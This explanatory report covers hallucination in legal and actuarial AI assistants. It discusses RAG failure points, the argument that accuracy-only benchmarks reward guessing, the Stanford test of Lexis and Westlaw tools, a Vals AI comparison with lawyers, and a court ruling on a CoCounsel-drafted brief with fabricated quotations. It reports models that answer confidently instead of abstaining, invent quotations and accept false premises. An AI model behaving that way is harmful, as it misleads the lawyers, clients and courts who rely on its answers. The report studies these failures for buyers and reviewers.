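# Hallucination and human review in AI assistants for legal compliance and actuarial guidance

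## How these assistants work and what counts as an error

AI assistants for legal compliance and actuarial guidance answer questions asked in ordinary language about statutes, regulations, professional standards and insurance calculations. Law firms, insurers and government offices use them to find rules faster than by searching by hand. Lawyers took up the technology early. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) cites a January 2024 count in which at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms had begun to use some form of AI.

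Each of these assistants runs on a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data that companies use to build many different products. The foundation models discussed here are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A domain assistant is a question-answering product built on a foundation model for one field, such as law or actuarial work (calculating insurance and pension risks).

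Domain assistants sometimes hallucinate. In this report, a hallucination is an answer that states something false or claims that a source supports a statement when it does not. Researchers use the word in several ways. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also counts logical contradictions as hallucinations, and it sorts causes by whether they lie in the training data, the training process or the running of the finished model. The usual remedy is human-in-the-loop review, which requires a person to check the assistant's output before anyone uses it and allows them to correct or reject it. The reviewer has to look for different things depending on where in the system the error arose.

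### The path of one question

Suppose a compliance officer at a German insurer learns that a colleague has just emailed a file of customers' medical details to the wrong broker. The officer asks the firm's assistant how long the firm has to report this to the data protection authority. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, sets the deadline. In the text that took effect in 2018, a firm must report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 separately covers telling the customers.

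A foundation model working alone would answer from what it learned in training. Most domain assistants instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds to answer from. Magesh and colleagues describe this as moving the model from a closed-book to an open-book setting. Retrieval helps, but every step in the process can fail.

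Before anyone asks a question, the builder of the assistant splits the documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long, so that the search can match a question to a specific piece of text. A badly placed cut separates text that belongs together. For example, Article 33 depends on the definition of a "personal data breach" in Article 4, which determines whether a misdirected email counts. A search that returns only the passage with Article 33 misses that definition. In an actuarial manual, a cut through a table can leave rows of figures without their column headings.

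The assistant then searches for relevant passages. Many systems convert the question and every passage into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and pick the passages nearest to the question. Similar wording is a poor guide to legal relevance. The US rule on breaches of health data also describes a duty to report in much the same vocabulary, and it allows up to 60 days. The rule is useless to a German insurer, but a search that ignores jurisdiction could rank it near the top. Magesh and colleagues point out that passages that only look relevant make answers worse on general question-answering tasks. They expect the problem to be more severe in law, where text from the right jurisdiction and year may still not apply because some special condition is missing.

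The software then assembles the prompt, the full text that the model receives: the builder's standing instructions, the retrieved passages and the officer's question. The prompt therefore omits any facts the officer left out, such as that the data were medical, and includes any the officer got wrong. For example, the officer might have asked instead, "Since we have 30 days to report, which form do we use?" This is a false-premise question, meaning that it assumes something untrue. A good answer must correct the premise, but chat systems tend to accept it and build on it. Magesh and colleagues consider this particularly dangerous for people without a lawyer, who are less likely to notice that the question was wrong.

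The model then writes the answer, which can contradict the retrieved passage even when the right passage is in the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) classes this as an intrinsic hallucination; an extrinsic one conflicts with the training data or with real-world facts. In law, an intrinsic hallucination can occur when a special rule displaces a general one. The training data may have contained far more text about the general rule, and the model's output may follow the training data rather than the retrieved exception.

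The answer usually includes a citation. In some designs the model writes the citation as part of its text, and in others the software attaches links to passages that the search returned. Neither kind of citation proves that the cited passage supports the sentence next to it. The officer still has to open the link, read the article and decide whether it fits the case, while the 72-hour period is running.

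### Why a model guesses

None of this explains why a model that lacks the answer produces one anyway. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an account in two parts, one for each main stage of training. (Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes the GPT models.)

In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. One might suppose that false output comes from false training text, and some of it does. But the paper asks what would happen if every training sentence were true, and finds that errors would still appear. The argument compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can serve as such a sorter: it assigns a probability to each candidate statement, and one can label as valid every statement whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Now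 test the sorter on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. In simplified form, the theorem reads:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (valid answers ÷ possible wrong answers) − δ

The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong. For example, a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and only two acceptable responses, the right date and "I don't know". So a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones will often write false ones.

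This problem is worst for facts that follow no pattern. Under simplified assumptions, the paper shows that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Spelling rules recur constantly, and models rarely get them wrong. The same reasoning plausibly applies to compliance, though Kalai and colleagues did not test it there. Many web pages repeat the 72-hour deadline, while a filing date in one regulator's bulletin may appear on a single page. An assistant's accuracy on well-known rules is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on obscure ones.

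This theory explains invented citations less well. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that models often invent references even though books and articles usually appear in many places. They suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, a legal assistant should look up its citations and never compose them from memory.

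Developers try to remove such errors in the second stage, post-training, but most of the benchmarks they use to compare models reward guessing. A typical benchmark awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know"; the tenth gave partial credit. Since developers select data and designs by these scores, their products also come to favor guessing.

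The proposed repair is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this figure as 2; its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) With a 90% chance of being right, answering earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average. At 75% it earns nothing, and at 60% it loses 0.6, so a model built to maximise this score would abstain.

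Kalai and colleagues tested how four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) responded to stated penalties for wrong answers, using 4,326 short factual questions from a public test called SimpleQA. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is the score for answering "I don't know" to every question. The questions were general knowledge and newer models have since appeared, so these scores are weak evidence of how a compliance tool bought today would perform. It is still worth testing such a tool for the same overconfidence.

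The same experiment shows why developers may hesitate to fix it. The researchers added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, with no stated penalty, the share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. The score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that wrong answers dropped from about 44% to about 14%. A compliance department would probably accept fewer correct answers in exchange for far fewer wrong ones, but a leaderboard based on accuracy alone would rank the safer system lower.

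Even with retrieval, a model that developers have tuned to tests that reward guessing still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Retrieval may also not help at all with calculation errors.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. Cossio relays a proof by other researchers that any computable language model must hallucinate. For any given model, the proof constructs a set of right answers that differs from the model's output somewhere. Kalai and colleagues reply that one could easily build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a fixed list of questions with their answers, and having it respond "I don't know" to everything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, OpenAI also rejects inevitability because models can abstain, but accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%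 because some questions have no available answer. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof allows only one correct output per question and so treats abstention as failure. A firm doesn't have to treat it that way, and can decide how many unanswered queries it will accept to get fewer wrong answers.

### Correct, grounded, and neither

The error typology used here comes from Magesh and colleagues, who devised it for a Stanford test of commercial legal research tools. An answer is correct if it is true and relevant, and grounded if its cited sources support it. The table applies these labels to the German officer's question.

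| Label | Meaning | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True and relevant to the question | "Report the breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it." |
| Incorrect | Contains any false information | "You have 30 days to report the breach." |
| Refused | Gives no answer, or an irrelevant one | "I cannot help with questions about data breaches." |
| Grounded | Correct, with a source that supports the statement and applies | "Report it within 72 hours (GDPR, Article 33)." |
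| Ungrounded | Correct, with no source for the key statement | "Data protection law gives you 72 hours." |
| Misgrounded | Correct, with a source that does not support the statement or does not apply | "Report it within 72 hours (GDPR, Article 34)." |

Only correct answers receive a groundedness label. Incorrect and misgrounded answers count as hallucinations. Refused and ungrounded answers count as incomplete, since they lack something the user needs but contain nothing false.

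Under this scheme, an answer counts as correct if what it says is true, even if it does not fully address the question. Suppose the officer had asked whom the firm must notify, and the assistant named the authority but left out the customers, whom Article 34 also requires the firm to tell when the risk to them is high. That answer could count as correct, although the firm might break the law by relying on it. A hallucination rate can therefore understate the share of answers that would do harm.

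In computer science, "grounded" also has a different meaning. It describes an answer that sticks to the documents supplied, even if they were the wrong ones. If the search supplies the US health rule and the assistant tells a German insurer "60 days", the answer is grounded in that sense but wrong. A buyer who reads that a product gives "grounded" answers needs to ask which sense the vendor means.

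A real citation can still mislead. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research assistant from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 case from a federal court in Virginia, but a different judge wrote the opinion. In another exchange, the tool relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Its link led to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes *Casey* and that no court has overturned. Someone who checked only that the linked case existed and was still good law would have missed the error.

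The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. That seems right, since a reviewer can often expose an invented case by looking up its name. When a real case is cited misleadingly, the reviewer has to open the source, understand it, work out what authority it carries and compare it with the sentence it is supposed to support.

Error rates also depend on whether statements or answers are counted. A claim-level rate is the share of individual statements that are faulty, and an answer-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one faulty statement. The gap between them grows as answers get longer. If 2% of statements are faulty and the faults are independent, about 10% of five-statement answers and about 33% of twenty-statement answers contain an error. A tool that writes long answers can therefore look worse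 than an equally reliable tool that writes short ones, and its answers take longer to check.

### Pre-built tools and configured assistants

Who can fix a faulty step depends on who set it up. When a firm buys an assistant as a pre-built tool, the vendor has already chosen the foundation model, the documents, how to split them, the search method and the standing instructions. The alternative is an assistant that users configure and test on their own documents.

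When an answer is wrong, an insurer that runs its own configuration can look at the passages the search returned. If Article 33 is missing from them, the fault lies in the splitting or the search. If Article 33 is there and the answer contradicts it, the fault lies in the generation step, and the insurer can change the instructions or the model. The buyer of a pre-built tool often sees only the question and the answer. Magesh and colleagues found that the vendors they studied published little technical detail. LexisNexis, for instance, has stated that every prompt goes through at least five "crucial checkpoints", but a customer cannot tell from this which checkpoint failed.

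Configuration also lets a firm narrow the collection. A German insurer that loads only its own manuals and the law in force in Germany excludes the American 60-day rule from every search. Somebody must keep the collection current, because a firm that loads last year's manual will get last year's answers, with accurate citations to that manual. The collection also won't support answers to questions outside its scope, so the assistant needs instructions to abstain from answering them and tests to show that it does.

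### What makes law and actuarial work hard

Ordinary factual questions have answers that are the same everywhere and can be found in one document. But legal rules vary by place and date, and a superseded rule may read just like its replacement. Exceptions to a general rule are often in another chapter or statute. In common-law systems, where judges make law through their decisions, the rule may be spread across a series of cases, and there may be no document that settles a new question. The best answer is then a statement of uncertainty, which accuracy tests have discouraged.

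Actuarial work shares these difficulties, because professional standards and insurance regulations also change and differ between countries. In addition, a wrong number has no visible sign of being wrong. For example, a payment of €100,000 due in ten years is worth €74,409 today if discounted at 3% a year, but €67,556 at 4%. If the applicable standard requires 3% and the assistant uses 4%, the liability comes out about 9% too low, even though the arithmetic is correct. With no suspicious case name to look up, a reviewer must know which rate applies on that date or redo the calculation from the source to find the error.

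### Who checks, and how much

A firm may have a person review every output, a sample of outputs, or only those that software has flagged as doubtful. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers in a month and 100 of them contain an error.

Review of every output is the only one of the three arrangements in which a person reads all 1,000 answers. If that person notices 70 of the 100 errors, the other 30 go out. This arrangement is also the slowest, because the reviewer must check each statement and citation separately.

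In a random sample of 50 answers, the reviewer will see about five of the errors, and the other 95 or so will reach users unreviewed. Sampling is mainly useful for estimating how often the assistant is wrong. It often misses rare faults. A fault that affects 1% of answers has roughly a 60% chance of not appearing in the sample.

If the reviewer sees only flagged outputs, how well the review works depends on the flagging software. The software's recall is the share of real errors that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the software flags 160 answers, 80 of them wrong. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 50%. The reviewer reads 160 answers instead of 1,000, but never sees 20 of the wrong answers and still has to recognise the other 80 as wrong.

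That last step can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. A reviewer might approve a 30-day deadline because the answer reads well and includes a link, although the linked article gives 72 hours. The bias can weaken all three arrangements. Flagging adds a further risk, because a reviewer may assume that somebody has already checked any answer without a flag.

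## The Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw assistants

How much checking an assistant needs depends on how often it is wrong. In 2023 and 2024, the main sellers of legal research software in the United States told lawyers that their new assistants hardly ever hallucinated. Magesh and colleagues, from Stanford and Yale, tested those claims in spring 2024. The vendors have since upgraded or replaced the products, so the error rates below describe earlier products. The reasons for the errors are probably less dated, because many of them come from the way law is organised.

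### What the vendors claimed

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have historically shared most of the US legal research market. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they released three tools that use RAG. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only a library of guides, templates and checklists that the company's lawyers write.

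LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content and building in "checks and balances". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". According to Magesh and colleagues, none of the three had published clear evidence for these claims.

The meaning of LexisNexis's promise depends on the word "linked". Jeffrey Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, told the legal technology blog LawSites that a link lets the user open the source, and that a citation without one is one the company could not validate (*Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). Read literally, the promise was only that links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could satisfy this promise by linking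 every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling on school segregation.

Thomson Reuters used the term loosely as well. One of its executives defined hallucinations as plausible answers that are completely false. Another, Mike Dahn, said in a LawSites podcast that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but the next sentence was about made-up case names and statutes. A lawyer could easily have taken "nearly zero" to cover wrong answers in general.

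### How the researchers tested the tools

The researchers assembled 202 questions and preregistered them on March 22, 2024, filing the list publicly before running the test, though they had already tried one question. Preregistration prevents a team from running many questions and then reporting mainly the ones the tools got wrong. Forty questions came word for word from a bar exam course and an existing legal benchmark, and the researchers wrote or adapted the rest.

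| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four factors of fair use in copyright law? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels. |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a named 1994 case? |

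The Sixth Circuit is one of the regional federal appeals courts. These courts sometimes disagree, so the same legal question can have different correct answers in Ohio and California.

The researchers pasted each question into a fresh conversation and saved the reply. They ran the questions on Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between March 22 and April 22, and on Westlaw's assistant from May 23 to 27. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, without a document collection. They instructed GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". This made its answers easier to compare with those of the legal tools, but it also discouraged the model from expressing uncertainty. A more cautious instruction might have produced fewer false answers from GPT-4, so the comparison may favor the legal products somewhat.

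Three people scored the answers by hand, using the labels from the previous section. The standard was strict: one false statement made an answer incorrect even if the statement did not affect the conclusion. A fourth person then scored 48 of the answers from the written instructions alone, without seeing the earlier labels, and agreed with them on 41, or 85.4%. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

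κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers report a kappa of 0.77, which is good agreement for legal judgments and implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the answers. The two scorings still differed on about one answer in seven, so differences of a few points between products mean little.

### The results

The table gives the share of all 202 questions in each category, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix. Incomplete answers are refusals and correct statements without a source. The last column excludes them and shows how many of the direct answers contained a hallucination.

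| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 34 questions (fourth column), but Lexis+ AI gave 165 direct answers and Ask Practical Law AI gave only 74. A direct answer from Ask Practical Law AI was almost as likely to be hallucinated as one from GPT-4. The hallucination rate across all questions can mislead because incomplete answers lower it. On 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision treated another, Ask Practical Law AI gave only incomplete answers and so recorded no hallucinations, while Lexis+ AI hallucinated on eight and answered eight accurately.

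Declining to answer is not a fault in itself, because the lawyer then knows to look elsewhere and usually loses only a little time. A firm that wants to know how many false answers its lawyers will get for every 100 questions needs false answers as a share of all questions, while a lawyer looking at an answer on the screen needs them as a share of direct answers.

Westlaw's assistant hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI. The researchers suggest this is partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were spread evenly and independently through the text, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its hallucination rate among direct answers from 21% to roughly 31%. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length probably accounts for less than half of the gap.

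Retrieval helped most with obscure facts. When the researchers asked who had written ten randomly chosen court opinions, GPT-4 hallucinated on nine. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's assistant hallucinated on none, but Lexis+ AI gave incomplete responses to seven of the questions and Westlaw's assistant to nine. This fits the account by Kalai and colleagues, in which models guess at facts that rarely appear in their training data. On 20 questions about well-established legal rules, GPT-4 hallucinated once, Lexis+ AI never, and Westlaw's assistant nine times, even though it appears to have run on GPT-4. Retrieval can apparently make a model worse at questions it would have answered correctly from training. Both sets of questions are too small for firm conclusions, but the results give buyers a reason to test easy questions as well as hard ones.

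The tools handled questions with false premises fairly well. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on four of the 22 and Westlaw's assistant on five. For these questions, the researchers also counted an answer as correct if the tool reported finding nothing relevant.

The researchers deliberately chose hard questions to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem. None of these figures therefore estimates how often the tools erred in daily use, and only the vendors know what lawyers really ask the tools. With 202 questions, the figures also have a sampling error of about five percentage points either way for the 17% results and about six for Westlaw's 33%.

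### Three errors in detail

Westlaw's assistant stated that a paragraph in Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes the deadlines for asking a court to decide whether a debt survives bankruptcy "jurisdictional". If they were jurisdictional, a court would have no power to hear a late request, even if the other side never objected. The rule contains no such paragraph, and in *Kontrick v. Ryan* (2004) the Supreme Court held that deadlines under a related provision were not jurisdictional. The researchers think the statement came from one of the search results, a 1996 bankruptcy court decision that *Kontrick* had probably made obsolete.

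If they are right, the search returned an outdated opinion, and the model then presented the view in that opinion as the text of the rule. The second mistake made the first harder to notice, because a reader would give a federal rule more weight than an old decision by a lower court. But anyone who opened Rule 4007 would have seen that the paragraph was missing.

The error in the abortion example from the previous section is harder to catch. Lexis+ AI relied on the overruled *Casey* test but linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. Since *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the correct standard has been rational basis review, which requires only a reasonable connection between a law and a legitimate aim. Shepard's, the LexisNexis citation service, marks cases with symbols that show how later courts have treated them, and *Reynolds* had a positive symbol. That symbol was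 accurate for *Reynolds*, but it didn't cover the older case that the answer relied on.

The researchers had run that question on Lexis+ AI before they finalised their list, so they left its answer out of the results. But Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake in the counted test. It stated the old rule even though its search had found the right information. It cited three articles that all discuss the overturning of *Casey*, one of which has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

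In the exchange about the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI first retrieved an irrelevant order, *Luther v. Locke*. The order is about 900 words long and uses the word "judge" nine times, and its plaintiff is called William Luther. The researchers suspect that these words made the order's embedding similar to that of the judge's name. A search that always returns its closest matches will return something even when the person does not exist.

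The model then based its answer on the order. It called the opinion notable, although the order was unpublished and only one decision outside the same dispute had cited it. It also mentioned "Judge Ellis's decision", which should have alerted a careful reader that the named author was wrong. Judge Brinkema wrote the order. The benchmark contained two questions about Wilgarten. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on both, Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers, and Westlaw's assistant and GPT-4 answered both accurately.

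### Where the errors came from

The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not which passages it had passed to the model. They inferred the likely causes of each hallucination by comparing the documents with the answer. The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers had several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
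| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not legally apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reading or reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Legal search is hard partly because a lawyer must often analyse a problem before knowing what to look for. One bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, which matched the question's wording, but the relevant issue was negligence. Lexis+ AI made a similar error when the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts. It relied on a definition of "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

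A document on the right subject may still not apply to the question. One question concerned deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, and Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in the US Tax Court. Other answers got the ranking of courts wrong. Westlaw's assistant stated that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as good law while citing the case that had overturned it. Whether a decision still has authority depends on what other courts did later. The decision's own text cannot contain that information, so a search that compares only text will miss it.

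Westlaw's KeyCite system puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point. In many answers, Westlaw's assistant stated a proposition from an overruled or reversed case without a citation. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the text and left out any red-flagged case. If so, the software removed the warning but kept the bad statement. That is worse for a reviewer than a flagged citation, because the statements most likely to be false have no source to check.

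A good tool would report when a legal question is unsettled, but tools can also describe settled law as unsettled. In the test, Lexis+ AI wrongly described the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama as not having settled how employees must prove retaliation for taking medical leave. The most recent controlling case, which the answer cited, had settled it. The contrary decisions in the answer were older and came from lower courts. A reviewer who takes hedged language as a sign of care would miss this kind of error.

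Reading errors were the most common cause of hallucinations in Westlaw's assistant. It retrieved relevant cases and then misreported them, sometimes stating the opposite of what the court had decided. In one case, the court described an announcement by the company behind the virtual world Second Life that it would recognise users' intellectual property. The assistant reported this as the court's own ruling. Such mistakes are elementary, but finding them requires reading the case.

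The table also suggests that better search would have been the most useful fix for Lexis+ AI, while Westlaw's assistant more often had usable material and misread it. A more capable foundation model should reduce misreading, but it would help less when the search doesn't find the controlling case.

### The argument over fairness

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, the tool restricted to practice guides, and did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Critics called the comparison unfair. Artificial Lawyer's *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis* (2024) argued that the researchers had queried the wrong body of information.

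One focus of the dispute was the researchers' question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that established a right to same-sex marriage. She did not dissent. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and attributed her supposed dissent to her views on international copyright. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked Westlaw's assistant the same question and got a correct answer.

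Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for legal research in primary sources. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, told LawSites that the team had asked for access to the Westlaw product three times without success. He thought the refusals illustrated the lack of transparency described in the study. Magesh and colleagues also point out that Thomson Reuters marketed Practical Law as a source of accurate answers "across all major practice areas". The comparison was uneven because Thomson Reuters had withheld the Westlaw product.

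Thomson Reuters then granted the researchers access, and they published new results on May 30. The critics were right that the two products differed. Westlaw's assistant answered accurately about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

LexisNexis had other objections. Pfeifer said that the researchers never contacted the company, that its own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination, and that the study defined the term more broadly than others do. He added that LexisNexis had upgraded its retrieval system in late April, after the researchers tested it. The complaint about timing is fair, and the researchers acknowledge that their results do not cover the upgraded version. The complaint about the definition is weaker, because a real link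 does not help a lawyer who relies on a false rule. On June 1, two days after the researchers had added the Westlaw assistant, LexisNexis was nevertheless promoting the study in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), which emphasized the company's lead over Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters also cited lower rates from internal testing. Readers can't verify either company's internal figures without the questions, answers and scoring rules. The researchers released half of their material and held back the rest so that nobody could tune a product to the test.

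### A test against lawyers in 2025

A tool's error rate is little help in deciding whether to use it unless one knows how often lawyers err without it. The Stanford study did not compare the tools with lawyers. In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published *VLAIR*, a legal research report that compared three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers from a US firm.

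Six large law firms helped write 200 questions typical of private practice, with reference answers. Vals AI collected the products' responses in July 2025. The lawyers got the same questions and instructions, had two weeks, and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians then scored each response without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

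The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the three legal products averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. The lawyers' accuracy was 71%, according to a press release from Alexi, one of the vendors. The legal products scored six points higher than ChatGPT on sources, on average. That is a modest advantage for products with specialised databases, but it matters to reviewers, who can check a well-sourced answer faster.

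These scores can't be read as hallucination rates because evaluators could give partial credit. An accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of the answers contained something false. ChatGPT, for instance, sometimes reported that it could not find a judgment, answered from its own knowledge anyway, and received partial credit. Under the Stanford scheme, such an answer would have been incomplete if true and a hallucination if false. The two tests also used different questions, so the difference between their figures does not measure progress since 2024.

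Vals AI notes that the lawyers tended to write shorter answers, which could have lowered their score by leaving out elements of the reference answer. They received fewer zeros than the AI products. A client might well prefer a brief answer that is right on the main point, but the scoring did not fully reward such answers.

| Comparison by question | AI products ahead | Lawyers ahead |
|---|---|---|
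| Types of question, out of ten | 6 | 4 |
| Average lead on questions where they were ahead | 31 points | 9 points |

The AI products scored higher on 150 of the questions, but the lawyers did better where a question required context, judgment or the comparison of several jurisdictions. The Stanford researchers had found a similar weakness in how AI products handled multiple jurisdictions. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average than on the others, although ChatGPT's did not fall. One question required a survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi relied on an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers answered correctly but with weak citations.

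Vals AI stated in each question which jurisdiction's law to search, which made the search easier than it often is in practice. One question accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products identified the error and answered under the right law. Vals AI dropped the question from the results. This is only one example, but it is an encouraging sign that AI products can detect false premises.

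The report's largest gap is the absence of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Thomson Reuters had taken part in the first Vals report, in February 2025. That report covered tasks such as summarising documents and extracting information from them, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

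Vals AI allows vendors to withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part in the research test and then did not want its results made public. If vendors with poor results withdraw, the published average will be higher than the average of everyone tested. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind scoring reduces that concern, but it cannot recover withdrawn results. For a firm that subscribes to Westlaw or Lexis, the report is only indirect evidence, because it shows what comparable products could do in mid-2025.

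### A court finds errors in a CoCounsel draft

In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit described how the office of Steven Howe, a court-appointed defense lawyer in a drug case, used CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters product. The office acquired CoCounsel, by then part of Westlaw, in August 2025. A member of Howe's staff uploaded court documents to it, and it produced the first draft of an appeal brief. The judges became suspicious when they saw the name of the file Howe submitted, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

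The brief argued that the trial judge should not have increased the sentence for a leadership role in the crime. It attributed three fabricated quotations to real legal authorities and misstated two earlier decisions. It claimed that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed such an increase, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had rejected an increase, but over a method of counting that was unrelated to Howe's appeal, and the defendant had conceded that he supervised others.

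These mistakes resemble the ones the Stanford researchers recorded in 2024. The cases were real, and the reversed holding in *Washington* is the sort of misreading they found in Westlaw's older assistant. The judges cited the Stanford study when they warned that lawyers must know a tool's weaknesses even if a trusted company sells it. They removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline.

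A single case cannot show how often CoCounsel makes errors, because courts have no reason to write about drafts without them. Howe used the product to draft a brief, which is a different task from answering a research question. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), which connects the ruling with the Stanford study, also advises caution, because the study tested products older than the current CoCounsel and older than Protégé, the assistant that LexisNexis released in January 2025. The study's percentages therefore cannot be assumed to apply to either product.

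Howe told the court that he had spent six hours working in the file to supplement the software's draft. He admitted that he had not adequately verified it, and the brief he filed still contained all three false quotations.

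## Eight assistants tested on the GDPR and a civil code

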